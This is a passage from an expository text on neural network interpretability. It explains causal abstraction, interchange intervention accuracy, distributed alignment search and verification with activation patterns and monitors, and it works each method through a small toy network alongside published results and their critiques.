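3. Test the alignment with interchange interventions, which replace the group's activations on one input, the base, with those from another, the source.

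*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where", because the researcher first decides what the network might compute and then looks for where it does so.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular group of neurons before adding the third. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the group's activations from the source run into the base run should make the network answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Copying activations from a known input has an advantage over setting neurons to arbitrary values, because the algorithm specifies what the copied activations should represent.

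Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues credit the measure to a 2022 paper, and the 2021 study scored its alignments differently.

In the toy network, a swap between classes should change the answer, since the algorithm predicts the source's class. The four class A inputs and five class B inputs form 40 ordered pairs with one input from each class. In one such pair, the base is (0.7, 0.2), where h2 is 0.33, and the source is (0.2, 0.7), where h1 is 0.52. The new score is 0.52 + 0.33 − 0.6 = 0.25, so the answer changes from B to A as predicted.

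| Neuron swapped | Class B base, class A source | Class A base, class B source | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 37/40 (92.5%) |
| h2 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 3/40 (7.5%) |

All three failures for h1 have the same source, (0.5, 0.5). Its h1 of 0.30 is the lowest in class A, too low to bring the score above 0 when added to an h2 of 0.30 or less. The hypothesis that h1 carries the class is therefore a good approximation on these inputs but not an exact abstraction. The two rows of the table are not independent evidence, because their counts must add up to 40. Moving h1 from one input into another produces the same pair of values as moving h2 in the other direction, but the predicted answers are opposite.

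A researcher who only observed the network would probably have missed the difference between the neurons. Researchers train probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from a network's activations. A probe on h2 could classify all nine inputs correctly, since h2 is at least 0.45 in class A and at most 0.39 in class B. But that gap is usually too small to change the network's answer by itself. The 2021 study gives a more extreme example, in which a neuron holds the sum of two inputs perfectly but has an output weight of zero.

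IIA also depends on which pairs a researcher includes. Swaps between two inputs of the same class should not change the answer, and in the toy network they never do, whichever neuron is swapped. Adding those 32 pairs raises the IIA of h2 from 7.5% to 49%, though the neuron is unchanged. Because IIA is an average, it can also hide a serious failure. According to Geiger and colleagues, *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) instead measures a mismatch by its largest value over all interventions, so the three failed swaps would count as much as thirty.

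### An early test on BERT

The 2021 study applied the procedure to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The researchers generated the sentences from templates with an algorithm that also supplies the correct label. The algorithm compares matching words, then matching phrases, then the whole sentences. BERT, an early language model, reached 88.5% accuracy on new sentences, while an LSTM, an older kind of network, reached 46.3%.

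The researchers wanted to know whether BERT succeeded by working through the phrases in a similar way. They tested the algorithm's variables one at a time. For the variable that holds the relation between the two object phrases, for instance, they swapped activations at many places in BERT, using all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 correctly answered examples. For each place, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every swap gave the predicted answer and at least one swap changed the answer.

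On the toy data, this measure gives eight of the nine inputs for h1, all except (0.5, 0.5). It gives none for h2. The five class B inputs pass every swap among themselves, but none of those swaps should change the answer.

For almost every variable, the researchers found a sizeable set of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm, but the sets for the LSTM were much smaller. The best match for the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Probes detected the same relation almost everywhere the researchers looked, but swaps worked in only a few places.

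The result is partial, since each match holds only within its own set of examples and nobody tested the whole algorithm at once. The training data also helped, because it included separately labelled phrases that trained BERT on the relations the researchers later looked for. Without these phrases, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. But the LSTM was trained on the same phrases and still showed little of the structure, so the labels alone don't explain the match.

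Researchers can also impose an algorithm on a network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network so that swaps have the effects a chosen causal model predicts.

### Variables spread over many neurons

The procedure so far assumes that each variable has its own neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network for which this is true. The network checks whether the inputs are equal in both of two pairs or different in both. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1). Their values are equal only when x1 and x2 are, so together they correspond to the variable "the first pair is equal". In a network trained on a similar task, researchers found no such groups of neurons, but they did find the variables after rotating the activation space, which means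 describing the same vectors with a new set of axes.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduces distributed alignment search, a method that learns the rotation. Instead of swapping whole neurons, it swaps the activations along k chosen directions:

new h = h_base + Rᵀ(R h_source − R h_base)

Here h_base and h_source are activation vectors, and the k rows of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Multiplying by R gives the values along these directions, and multiplying by Rᵀ turns the difference back into neuron values. Components at right angles to these directions keep their values from the base input. Gradient descent adjusts R, but not the network's weights, to make the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. *Addressing divergent representations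 from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching (a common name for swapping activations) in a transformed set of axes.

In the toy network, the best single direction gives equal weight to both neurons, so R is about (0.71, 0.71). One of the three pairs on which swapping h1 failed has the base (0.6, 0.2), with activations (0.04, 0.30), and the source (0.5, 0.5), with activations (0.30, 0.45). For this pair, the new method adds 0.205 to both neurons, which gives activations of (0.245, 0.505), a score of 0.15 and the predicted answer, A. All 40 swaps succeed with the new method.

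We learn little about the toy network from that perfect IIA, because the score is the sum of the two neurons minus 0.6. Swapping along this direction copies the source's score, so the alignment only recovers the output. An alignment is more informative when its variable is an intermediate step that differs from the answer.

The 2023 paper reports perfect alignments on two tasks: deciding whether objects are equal and deciding whether one word implies another. On the second task, the aligned directions could be split into parts that encoded the identity of each word. The alignment for "this word implies that one" could therefore score perfectly even if the network had stored the two words but not yet combined them. The equality variable could not be split this way.

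With the original method, researchers must choose k, the number of directions for each variable, by hand and search for the best value. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this search with a learned mask that gradually determines k, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca.

The definition of abstraction allows changes of axes other than rotations. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore define implementing an algorithm relative to a chosen class of translations. The choice of class matters because critics object that powerful enough maps can match a network to almost any algorithm, and that even rotations can exploit spurious pathways.

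### A common language for interpretability

Rotated swaps don't fit the older definitions of intervention because they give neurons values that still depend partly on the base input, whereas an ordinary intervention sets neurons to constants. Geiger and colleagues' theory paper extends the definitions to operations that transform a variable's equation instead of replacing it. To count as changing separate variables, these operations must behave like ordinary interventions in two ways. Changes to different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same variable must override the first.

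With this extension, they claim to express a wide range of interpretability methods as forms of causal abstraction. These include activation patching, circuit analysis, steering (pushing activations in a chosen direction to alter behaviour) and sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. The methods differ in the smaller model they assume. Causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect passes through one component, assumes a chain of three variables: input, component and output. A purely behavioural test assumes only an input and an output. IIA becomes fidelity when every swap uses the same input as both base and source.

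Geiger and colleagues also treat abstract interpretation, the verification technique that propagates boxes through a network, as a special case of constructive abstraction. They prove that every constructive alignment combines three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. Pruning, merging neurons and recording neurons as on or off perform much the same operations, but causal abstraction adds a test that the result must pass.

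A shared definition makes the claims of different methods easier to compare, because each claim must specify a smaller model and the interventions it covers. Evidence for those claims still has to come from experiments on particular networks.

### Combining several algorithms

Exact matches are rare in trained networks, and an intermediate IIA is hard to interpret. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* raises the question of whether an explanation that passes 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. It proposes that a network may use different intermediate steps for different inputs, so the explanation should too.

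The study trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In layers 1 to 4, swaps worked well for each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum could be located. In the layers between, hypotheses such as "the first two numbers have been added" were right for only some inputs.

A combined causal model divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group its own algorithm. Inputs that no algorithm explains go to a trivial model, which has a single intermediate variable holding the final answer. The trivial model is always accurate but reveals nothing about the steps that lead to the answer. The study therefore reports both faithfulness (the IIA) and strength (the share of inputs assigned to a nontrivial algorithm). To build the groups, a program records the result of swapping each pair of inputs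 in both directions. It then repeatedly picks the algorithm that can cover the most remaining inputs while keeping faithfulness at or above a chosen minimum.

The clearest results come from a second task, evaluating logical expressions, which has 64 possible inputs. When the required faithfulness was 100%, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. At 80%, every algorithm covered all the inputs by itself, so combining them no longer helped.

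Some of this gain is automatic, because such a combination always covers at least as many inputs as its best member. The program also chooses and scores the groups using the same swaps. The groups need not follow any rule that a person could state, so a combined model may record that the network treats some inputs differently without explaining which ones or why.

### Finding the inputs an algorithm explains

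*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) addresses that last problem. It keeps a single algorithm and looks for the inputs that the algorithm explains. The researchers first find a candidate alignment for inputs that the network answers correctly, then connect two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A program searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. They then train a classifier to predict the group of a new input, both to test whether the grouping holds beyond the sample and to help describe the groups.

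In their first experiment, GPT-2 small learned to evaluate "(a and b) or c", where each letter stands for a comparison between two items in the prompt. The researchers began with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that one location in layer 7 holds the final answer. Its IIA was about 78%. In the grouped results, swaps worked among inputs where "a and b" is false, so the final answer depends only on c, and the location therefore apparently held c rather than the final answer.

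A calculation supports this reading. Suppose the place holds only c, and a, b and c are independent and each true half the time. A swap gives the predicted answer whenever c is true in the source, which is half the time. Otherwise it succeeds only if the base and source agree on "a and b", which happens in 10 cases out of 16. The expected IIA is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 81%, close to the observed figure.

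Li and colleagues then added "a and b" as a variable and repeated the procedure, which separated out a. They conclude that the network computes "(a and b) or c" rather than "(a or c) and (b or c)". The two formulas always give the same answer, so no test of fidelity could have distinguished them.

In the second experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered questions about a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer". The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Only 24% of input pairs passed in both directions. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, a pattern that earlier researchers had found by inspecting each position. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used features from inside the model selected inputs with an IIA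 of 98%.

The third result is weaker than it looks. Li and colleagues tried to isolate the part of a city's representation in Llama-3.1-8B that holds its language, and the IIA was only 14.3%. The IIA was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking cities. But a swap between two cities in the same group should leave the language unchanged, so an alignment that carried no information about language would also pass. The same problem arises when h2 is swapped among the toy network's class B inputs. The 2021 study guarded against this by requiring at least one swap that changes the answer. Li and colleagues interpret their result as a failure of the alignment, which preserves a few broad language clusters and loses the rest.

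Their method still needs a person to supply the task and the first hypothesis. Most hypotheses they tested have a single variable, and they expect large, well-explained groups to be harder to find when several variables interact and small errors add up.

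## Can a record of observed activations support a proof?

Interchange interventions, on-off patterns and observed boxes all start from a finite sample of inputs. Researchers who merge neurons so that the result holds for every input argue that a sample proves nothing about the inputs outside it. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a model used in a proof must not exclude any activation that the network produces. The nine vectors recorded from the toy network do not include the one that the input (3, 0.1) produces.

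Researchers who record activations argue that bounds valid for every input are often too loose to be useful and cover many inputs that never occur. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied a network that Audi developed to calculate a car's next position and direction from camera images. They report that a verifier that starts from all possible images always finds violations, but on images that experts reject because they look so unlike a real road, including some with no texture at all.

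### A proof with a condition attached

Cheng and colleagues combine the two positions by splitting the safety claim in two. They enclose the activation vectors of the training images in a region and prove that no vector in that region leads to an unsafe output. A monitor then checks, as the car drives, that each new vector lies in the region. This is called assume-guarantee reasoning because the proof relies on an assumption that the monitor has to check.

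In the toy network's class B box, the score is at most 0.04 + 0.39 − 0.6 = −0.17, so the network must answer B. In the class A box, the score is at least 0.30 + 0.45 − 0.6 = 0.15, so the network must answer A. Both statements hold for every input whose vector falls in the relevant box, recorded or not. The proofs use the data only to determine where the boxes are, and nobody has proved that future inputs will land in one.

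Under this assumption, the researchers proved that the Audi network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight ahead there, and they suspect the network itself is at fault. Recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum was often too coarse for a proof, so they sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons.

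The condition "the road bends right" also depends on data. Nobody can write it as a formula over pixels, so the researchers trained a small additional network to recognise it from the same late-layer neurons. The proof omits any right-hand bend that this network misses. If these missed bends make up a share γ of all inputs, the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the additional network did little better than random guessing.

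### Storing bounds instead of single vectors

A conditional proof is of little use if the monitor keeps warning about ordinary inputs. The robust on-off monitor that Cheng proposed in 2020 allows for changes of up to Δ in each number of a training input. The same idea works for ranges. If l and u are the bounds on a neuron's value under such changes, a range monitor stores, for neuron j,

L_j = the smallest l_j over all training inputs

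U_j = the largest u_j over all training inputs

In the on-off version, if 20 neurons could each be on or off for a given input, that input represents about a million words. A binary decision diagram can store these words compactly by leaving out the tests on those neurons.

Neither version ever warns about an input within Δ of a training input. Δ can instead apply to values in an earlier hidden layer, and the guarantee then covers inputs whose values at that layer are within Δ of a training input's. Loose bounds don't invalidate the guarantee, but they enlarge the record, which makes the monitor less likely to flag an unusual input.

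With Δ = 0.05, the toy network's class B box grows to [0, 0.09] for h1 and [0.225, 0.435] for h2. It now accepts (0.6, 0.1), which the original box rejected, and the proof of class B still works because the highest possible score is −0.075. With Δ = 0.1, the class A box grows to [0.20, 0.62] for h1 and [0.36, 0.60] for h2. It now accepts the ordinary input (0.3, 0.5), which the original box rejected, but the proof of class A fails because the box now contains vectors with scores as low as −0.04. Enlarging the record to avoid false warnings may therefore invalidate the proof it was meant to support.

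The construction reduced false warnings in Cheng's race-track test, but its guarantee does not cover the network's outputs. The toy input (0.4, 0.4) lies within 0.1 of (0.5, 0.5), which belongs to class A. With Δ = 0.1, a monitor that keeps one record for both classes is guaranteed not to warn about (0.4, 0.4), even though that input's score is exactly 0 and the network assigns it to class B.

### Patterns as specifications

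Another group of researchers starts from on-off patterns and asks a verifier to prove that every matching input gets the same answer. Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, write the statement to prove as

for every input x, if x matches pattern σ, then the output satisfies P

They find candidate patterns by training a decision tree to predict the network's output based on which neurons in a layer are on, then pass the candidates to a verifier.

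Such a pattern can also be a step in a larger proof. One rule requires an ACAS Xu aircraft network to advise "clear of conflict" for every input in a region. All 195 recorded inputs in that region matched one pattern in the fifth hidden layer. After tightening the pattern to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons, the researchers proved that every input in the region matches it, and that every matching input gets the required advice. The two proofs took 7 minutes, while a direct proof took 31. The result also covers unrecorded inputs in the region, because the recorded data only helped to find the pattern. For two other rules, no single pattern covered all the recorded inputs, so the researchers had to split the proof into cases.

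*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) uses activation patterns in place of the usual specification in robustness verification, a ball around a single input. A ball of radius ε contains every input whose values each differ from the original's by at most ε. The balls that can be verified are too small to contain new images. In one example, the training image closest to a test image of the digit 1 differed from it by about 0.53 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Changing that training image by 0.2 was enough to make the network classify it as an 8, so no provable ball around it could contain the test image.

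To find a pattern for a class, the program computes the share of the class's training inputs for which each neuron is on. It fixes the neuron as on if that share is at least δ, fixes it as off if the share is at most 1 − δ, and otherwise leaves it free. Lowering δ fixes more neurons, so fewer inputs match the pattern. The table shows this effect for the digit 1 on a network with four layers of 256 neurons.

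| δ | Matching test images of a 1 (out of 1,135) | Matching test images of other digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ at 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network labels every input matching the pattern as a 1, however far the input is from the training images. This pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1. With δ at 1.00, the pattern was so permissive that Marabou could rule out only two of the nine wrong labels, even within a ball of radius 0.2.

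If a pattern alone can't guarantee a class, the verifier can combine it with a ball around an input. In the toy network, setting δ to 0.6 gives class B the pattern 01, which three of its five inputs match. This pattern doesn't guarantee class B, because (3, 0.1) also matches it but isn't classified as B. Around the class B input (0.8, 0.1), the network outputs B throughout a ball of radius 0.25. If we consider only inputs that match 01, the radius can grow to 0.53.

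However, the network is no more robust than before. The larger ball still contains (1.1, 0.4), which the network assigns to class A, but the pattern excludes that input because h1 is on. The results of Geng and colleagues on CIFAR-10 photographs have the same limitation. They chose seven inputs with known adversarial examples nearby. Using patterns at δ = 0.9, they proved three of them safe at ten times the usual radius, but only for inputs that match the pattern and only against one wrong label each.

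### Releasing neurons that the proof doesn't need

A pattern found by counting usually fixes many neurons that the proof doesn't need. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* arranges patterns from coarse to fine. A pattern fixes each neuron as on or off, or leaves it free. Freeing a fixed neuron removes a condition, so the resulting coarser pattern matches every input that the finer one did, and usually more. The coarsest pattern leaves every neuron free and matches every input.

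This ordering also helps organise the search. If a pattern passes verification, every finer version passes too, because it matches a subset of the same inputs, and it follows that every coarser version of a failing pattern also fails. A minimal pattern passes but would fail if any further neuron were released. A network can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

The paper compares three ways to find smaller patterns:

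- Coarsen releases one neuron at a time and fixes it again if the proof fails. One pass is enough, because a neuron that the proof needs now will still be needed after others have been released.
- StochCoarsen releases a random group of neurons at once. If the proof succeeds, it continues with only the neurons that are still fixed.
- OptAdvPrune generates adversarial examples and keeps only the fixed neurons whose state differs in at least one of them. It calls the verifier only at the end, to check the result.

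For the digit 0, on the same kind of network with 1,024 hidden neurons, the results were:

| Method | Neurons fixed | Calls to the verifier | Test images of a 0 covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| Coarsen | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| StochCoarsen | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| OptAdvPrune | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

By comparison, balls of radius 0.2 around the training images covered none of the MNIST test images. The coverage figures include every image that matches the pattern, but the paper's definition of a specification also allows proofs restricted to a ball. Such a proof would not cover a matching image outside the ball. The exact percentages are uncertain, because the starting pattern for the digit 1 covers 70% of test images in this paper but 84% in the 2022 study.

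*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* also reports that the smaller patterns cover regions up to a billion times larger in volume than those of the starting patterns. Even a small widening per pixel can produce such an increase, because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and widening the range of each by 2.7% multiplies the volume by a billion. The estimate is also rough, because the program measures how far the region extends from one central image along each pixel separately and treats the result as a box.

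The paper's ACAS Xu example gives a more direct comparison with balls. For one kind of head-on encounter, it measures how much of the region where the network should advise "weak left" can be proved using each specification.

| Specification | Share of the region proved |
|---|---|
| Balls around three inputs | 4.2% |
| A separate pattern for each of the three | 7.6% |
| One pattern shared by the three | 10.6% |
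| One pattern learned from the whole region | 26.4% |
| The same pattern with unneeded neurons released | 32.4% |

Even the best pattern leaves two-thirds of the region unproved. The method is also limited by what verifiers can handle. For VGG-19, a large image classifier, the researchers could only estimate patterns for its 8,192 fully connected neurons. These patterns rejected every adversarial example in their test, which is experimental evidence but not a proof.

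### Which inputs the guarantee covers

A record of observed activations can support a proof about every input whose activations fit the record, but not a proof that the inputs the network receives in use will fit it.

| Use of the record | What one can prove | For which inputs | What depends on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed region with a monitor | The output is safe | Those whose activation vectors lie in the region | How many real inputs land there |
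| Robust monitor | There is no warning | Those within Δ of a training input | Whether ordinary new inputs come that close |
| Pattern as a specification | The network gives a particular label | Those that match, sometimes only within a ball | How many real inputs match |
| Pattern as a step in a larger proof | The original rule holds | All those the rule covers | Only how easily one finds the proof |

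The test images of the digit 1 give an estimate of that risk. Of the 1,135 images, 959 matched, so between about 82% and 87% of new images from the same source should match. A different camera or style of handwriting could change that figure, and no verifier can rule this out. A monitor can detect inputs that don't match, so that nobody relies on the proof for them.

If a proof guarantees a wrong label, a monitor can't detect the error. For example, three test images of other digits matched the pattern for 4 at δ = 0.99. If that pattern passes verification, the network is certain to label all three as 4.

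The 2025 tool *Prophecy*, which develops the work of Gopinath and colleagues, also uses the data to limit what it proves. Its proofs cover only inputs whose pixels and activations lie within the ranges observed in the training images that match the rule. One rule for the digit 5, which 4,332 training images matched, took 15 seconds to prove. For a rule about the digit 2, the verifier excluded six of the nine wrong labels and ran out of time on the other three. When a proof fails, the tool shrinks the set of inputs to be covered, if necessary to a single image, for which a proof is certain to succeed but gives almost no information.

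Without a proof, a rule that fits the data perfectly may not generalise. *Prophecy* also learned rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to predict when it would classify a vehicle correctly. The main rule for correct answers was right for every matching training image but for only 67% of matching test images. The reported figures imply that CLIP was correct on about 67% of all test images, so the rule had no predictive value.

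Some recent methods reduce the dependence on data. In *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025), recorded patterns only determine which balls to verify together. Inputs with similar patterns are easier to handle as a group, and a poor grouping slows verification without making the proof less valid. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) carries out the proof while the system runs. Its monitor calculates which states a controlled system could reach next and verifies the safety conditions there, so it doesn't need to predict where the system will go. The researchers tested it on a simulated meeting of two satellites.

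*BernBRS* (2026) uses patterns that restrict neurons to intervals, in networks whose activation functions are polynomials. It calculates an inner region, where every input produces a chosen kind of output, and an outer region, which contains all the inputs that do. These guarantees cover the whole permitted set of inputs without relying on a sample, but they don't establish whether an input between the two regions produces that kind of output.

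## Does agreement under intervention show how a network works?

A proof that every input matching an on-off pattern of neurons gets the same label doesn't show whether those neurons cause the label. Defenders of causal abstraction hold that intervention can settle this, because changing a part of the network distinguishes mechanism from correlation. Critics agree that a faithful model must pass intervention tests, but object that unfaithful models can pass them too.

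### Implications between neurons

*Neuron Dependency Graphs* (2022) makes a causal claim about its graphs, whose arrows are approximate implications between neurons' on-off states. The researchers extract the implications from the training data, and each graph has nodes for the network's answers as well as its neurons. For example, in a network that sorts digits into odd and even, neuron 31 is usually on when neuron 28 is, and neuron 26 is usually off when the answer is "even". A neuron's state is sufficient for an answer if an arrow leads from the state to the answer, and necessary if the arrow leads the other way.

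In the toy network, "class A implies h1 on" and "h1 off implies class B" hold for all nine inputs. "h1 on implies class A" holds for only four of the six inputs that turn h1 on, so it would probably get no arrow. Every implication that ends in "h2 on" also holds, but only because none of the nine inputs turns h2 off.

The implications between neurons found on training data also held with high accuracy on test data, both for image classifiers and for transformers that process language or program code. They appeared only after training, and they held in trained networks even on random inputs, so they reflect more than regularities in the data. *Neuron Dependency Graphs* also reports implications between neurons in two independently trained networks.

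That last finding shows why an implication isn't a cause. The two networks aren't connected, so switching on a neuron in one can't affect the other. Their neurons agree because they respond to the same inputs. The same can happen inside a single layer. In the toy data, h2 is on whenever h1 is, but forcing h1 on would leave h2 unchanged, because neither neuron feeds the other.

The researchers therefore intervened to make a network answer "2". They found the neurons sufficient for that class, followed the arrows to the neurons necessary for those, and switched on the necessary ones. The network then answered "2". The researchers concluded that the graph is a causal abstraction in the sense of *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, because it "unfolds" under intervention as the network does. Hu, one of the two developers, repeats the claim in a 2025 dissertation, *Neuro-symbolic program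 generation and execution for hybrid reasoning*.

In the toy network, forcing h1 off should produce class B, and it does. On the four class A inputs, the score becomes h2 − 0.6, which is at most −0.09. Forcing h1 on reveals a gap in the test, because the graph records only "on" and the result depends on the value the experimenter chooses. On the class B input (0.7, 0.1), setting h1 to 0.1 gives a score of −0.23 and leaves the answer at B, while setting it to 0.4 gives 0.07 and changes the answer to A.

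Forcing the network to output a class by changing chosen neurons shows that those neurons can control the answer, but not that the network normally uses them to reach it. A large enough change to many neurons in late layers might produce almost any class. Showing that the choice of neurons matters would require comparing the result with that of an equally large change to other neurons.

### A map flexible enough to fit any algorithm

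*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* raises a more general objection about the alignment map. In distributed alignment search, the map is a rotation that gives the activations new coordinates, and the method swaps some of those coordinates. The map must be reversible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be a rotation, or even linear.

The paper proves that without such a requirement, any algorithm for a task counts as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

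- One could list the possible inputs one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation vector that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values produced by actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally perform. The algorithm must also give the right answers, but its intermediate steps can be almost anything.

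An absurd algorithm for the toy network shows how this works. An input is odd if the first decimal digit of x1 is odd, and even otherwise. The variable P is the input's parity, and Q is the same as P for class A inputs and the opposite of P for class B inputs. The algorithm answers A when P and Q match, so it always gives the right class, although the parity step is unnecessary. Changing P alone reverses the answer, so swapping P between an odd input and an even one should reverse the class, while swapping it between two inputs of the same parity should change nothing.

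The network computes nothing like parity, but its nine activation vectors are all different, so a lookup table can identify each input from its vector. The map can give each vector two new coordinates, the input's parity and its row number in the data. The second input, (0.5, 0.6), becomes (odd, 2). Replacing its parity with that of the even input (0.2, 0.7) gives (even, 2), which no input has. The map can therefore turn this pair back into any unused activation vector, including one that the network assigns to class B. With suitable choices for the other new pairs, every swap gives the predicted answer and the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 100%.

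The table contains all the information about parity, and the network only turns the vectors it receives into classes. The first two steps of the trick depend on the paper's assumptions that layers keep inputs distinct and that the network can produce every output.

No rotation could pass this test. Both inputs in the example belong to class A, but the algorithm predicts that the swap produces class B. Swapping along any single direction lowers the base's score of 0.29 by less than 0.05, and swapping both directions copies the source, which is also in class A.

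### Perfect alignment with untrained networks

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so the researchers trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned whole neurons to variables. The second was linear, much like the rotations in distributed alignment search. The third was a reversible neural network, which made the map non-linear.

Their first task was to decide whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. The choice of map affected where the variables "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" seemed to be present in the network. With linear maps, the IIA for these variables dropped sharply in the third layer, which would suggest that they are present early and have gone by then. With non-linear maps, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached an IIA of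 over 80% on a network with random weights, which had never learned the task.

For one algorithm, however, IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. This algorithm copies the first object into a variable and does everything else in a single step. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but further tests suggested that the non-linear maps were too small to express it.

The second task used Pythia, a family of language models. A text introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and then describes Kristi giving something away. The model must name Juana as the recipient. The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

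Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with models of all four sizes. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size. It became worse for the two smaller models after training, perhaps because their activations had become harder to tell apart. The largest model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training began.

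These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. An untrained model can't, so the ability must have come from training the map. The map can detect the order of the names from the activations and return activations that happen to make the model print the right name. A high IIA then describes the map and network together and gives little information about the network alone.

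### Spurious pathways in linear maps

*Parasite Features* shows that allowing only linear maps doesn't solve the problem, because these can also create an effect that the network doesn't normally produce. The effect requires two directions in the space of activations. The discriminative direction separates inputs with some property from inputs without it, and moving along the steering direction changes the output. A parasite feature is a variable that an alignment map constructs by joining the two directions, although the network processes them independently.

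The paper's thought experiment starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing weights, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. Yet if a swap uses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number, the subject's gender appears to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are".

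The same construction works in the toy network if we add a third hidden neuron, g, that is 1 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones and has an outgoing weight of zero. Moving along the direction that raises h1 and h2 equally changes the score. The direction halfway between that one and g is (0.5, 0.5, 0.71). Suppose the base is (0.6, 0.2), which is even, and the source is (0.9, 0.2), which is odd. Both belong to class B, and their scores differ by only 0.05. The source is 0.73 further along the mixed direction, almost entirely because of g. Copying the source's position along this direction into the base adds 0.37 to both h1 and h2, which raises the score from −0.26 to 0.47 and changes the answer to A. The answer changes because the swap converts a difference in g, which has no effect on the score, into a change in h1 and h2.

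If a researcher's hypothesis predicts such changes, each one counts as a success and raises the IIA. The paper proves that a reversible linear map can always achieve this when

ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2 δ_disc)

Here, along the discriminative direction, every input lies farther than δ_disc from zero, on one side or the other, and ε_spread is the largest difference between two inputs of the same group. Along the steering direction, δ_steer is the distance from zero beyond which the output is settled, ε_max is the farthest any input lies from zero, and ε_gap is the smallest distance between an input and the threshold δ_steer. The two groups must therefore be compact and well separated compared with the push needed to settle the output. The two directions must not coincide, but they can be at right angles. A second theorem, with stricter conditions, covers rotations.

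The researchers tested the idea with maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, which rotate the activations and can then stretch or skew two of the new coordinates. On a billion-parameter Pythia model, they looked for the nonsensical rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. They measured how much a swap raised the odds of the verb form predicted by the rule. On held-out sentences, the more flexible maps had strong effects, while rotations had weaker and less consistent ones.

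The second case is more troubling because the hypothesis is plausible. It comes from a benchmark for interpretability methods, and it is that language models add two-digit numbers with a carry variable, as people do on paper. For 27 + 64, the ones digits produce a carry of 1, and the answer is 91. Replacing that carry with the one from 18 + 11, which is 0, should change the answer to 81. Llama-3.1-8B solves over 99% of such sums, but rotations don't reveal a carry variable in it, while the more flexible maps seemed to reveal one.

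The researchers moved the activations for randomly chosen sums to points across the plane formed by the two coordinates and recorded how each answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but moving the activations along the other diagonal changed the answer by ten. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

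Removing the two coordinates lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, and removing two random coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. This suggests that the model hardly needs the two original coordinates for addition, but it isn't conclusive because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The maps could also use the carry to change sums by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. The model may still compute a carry in a non-linear form that these maps can't capture.

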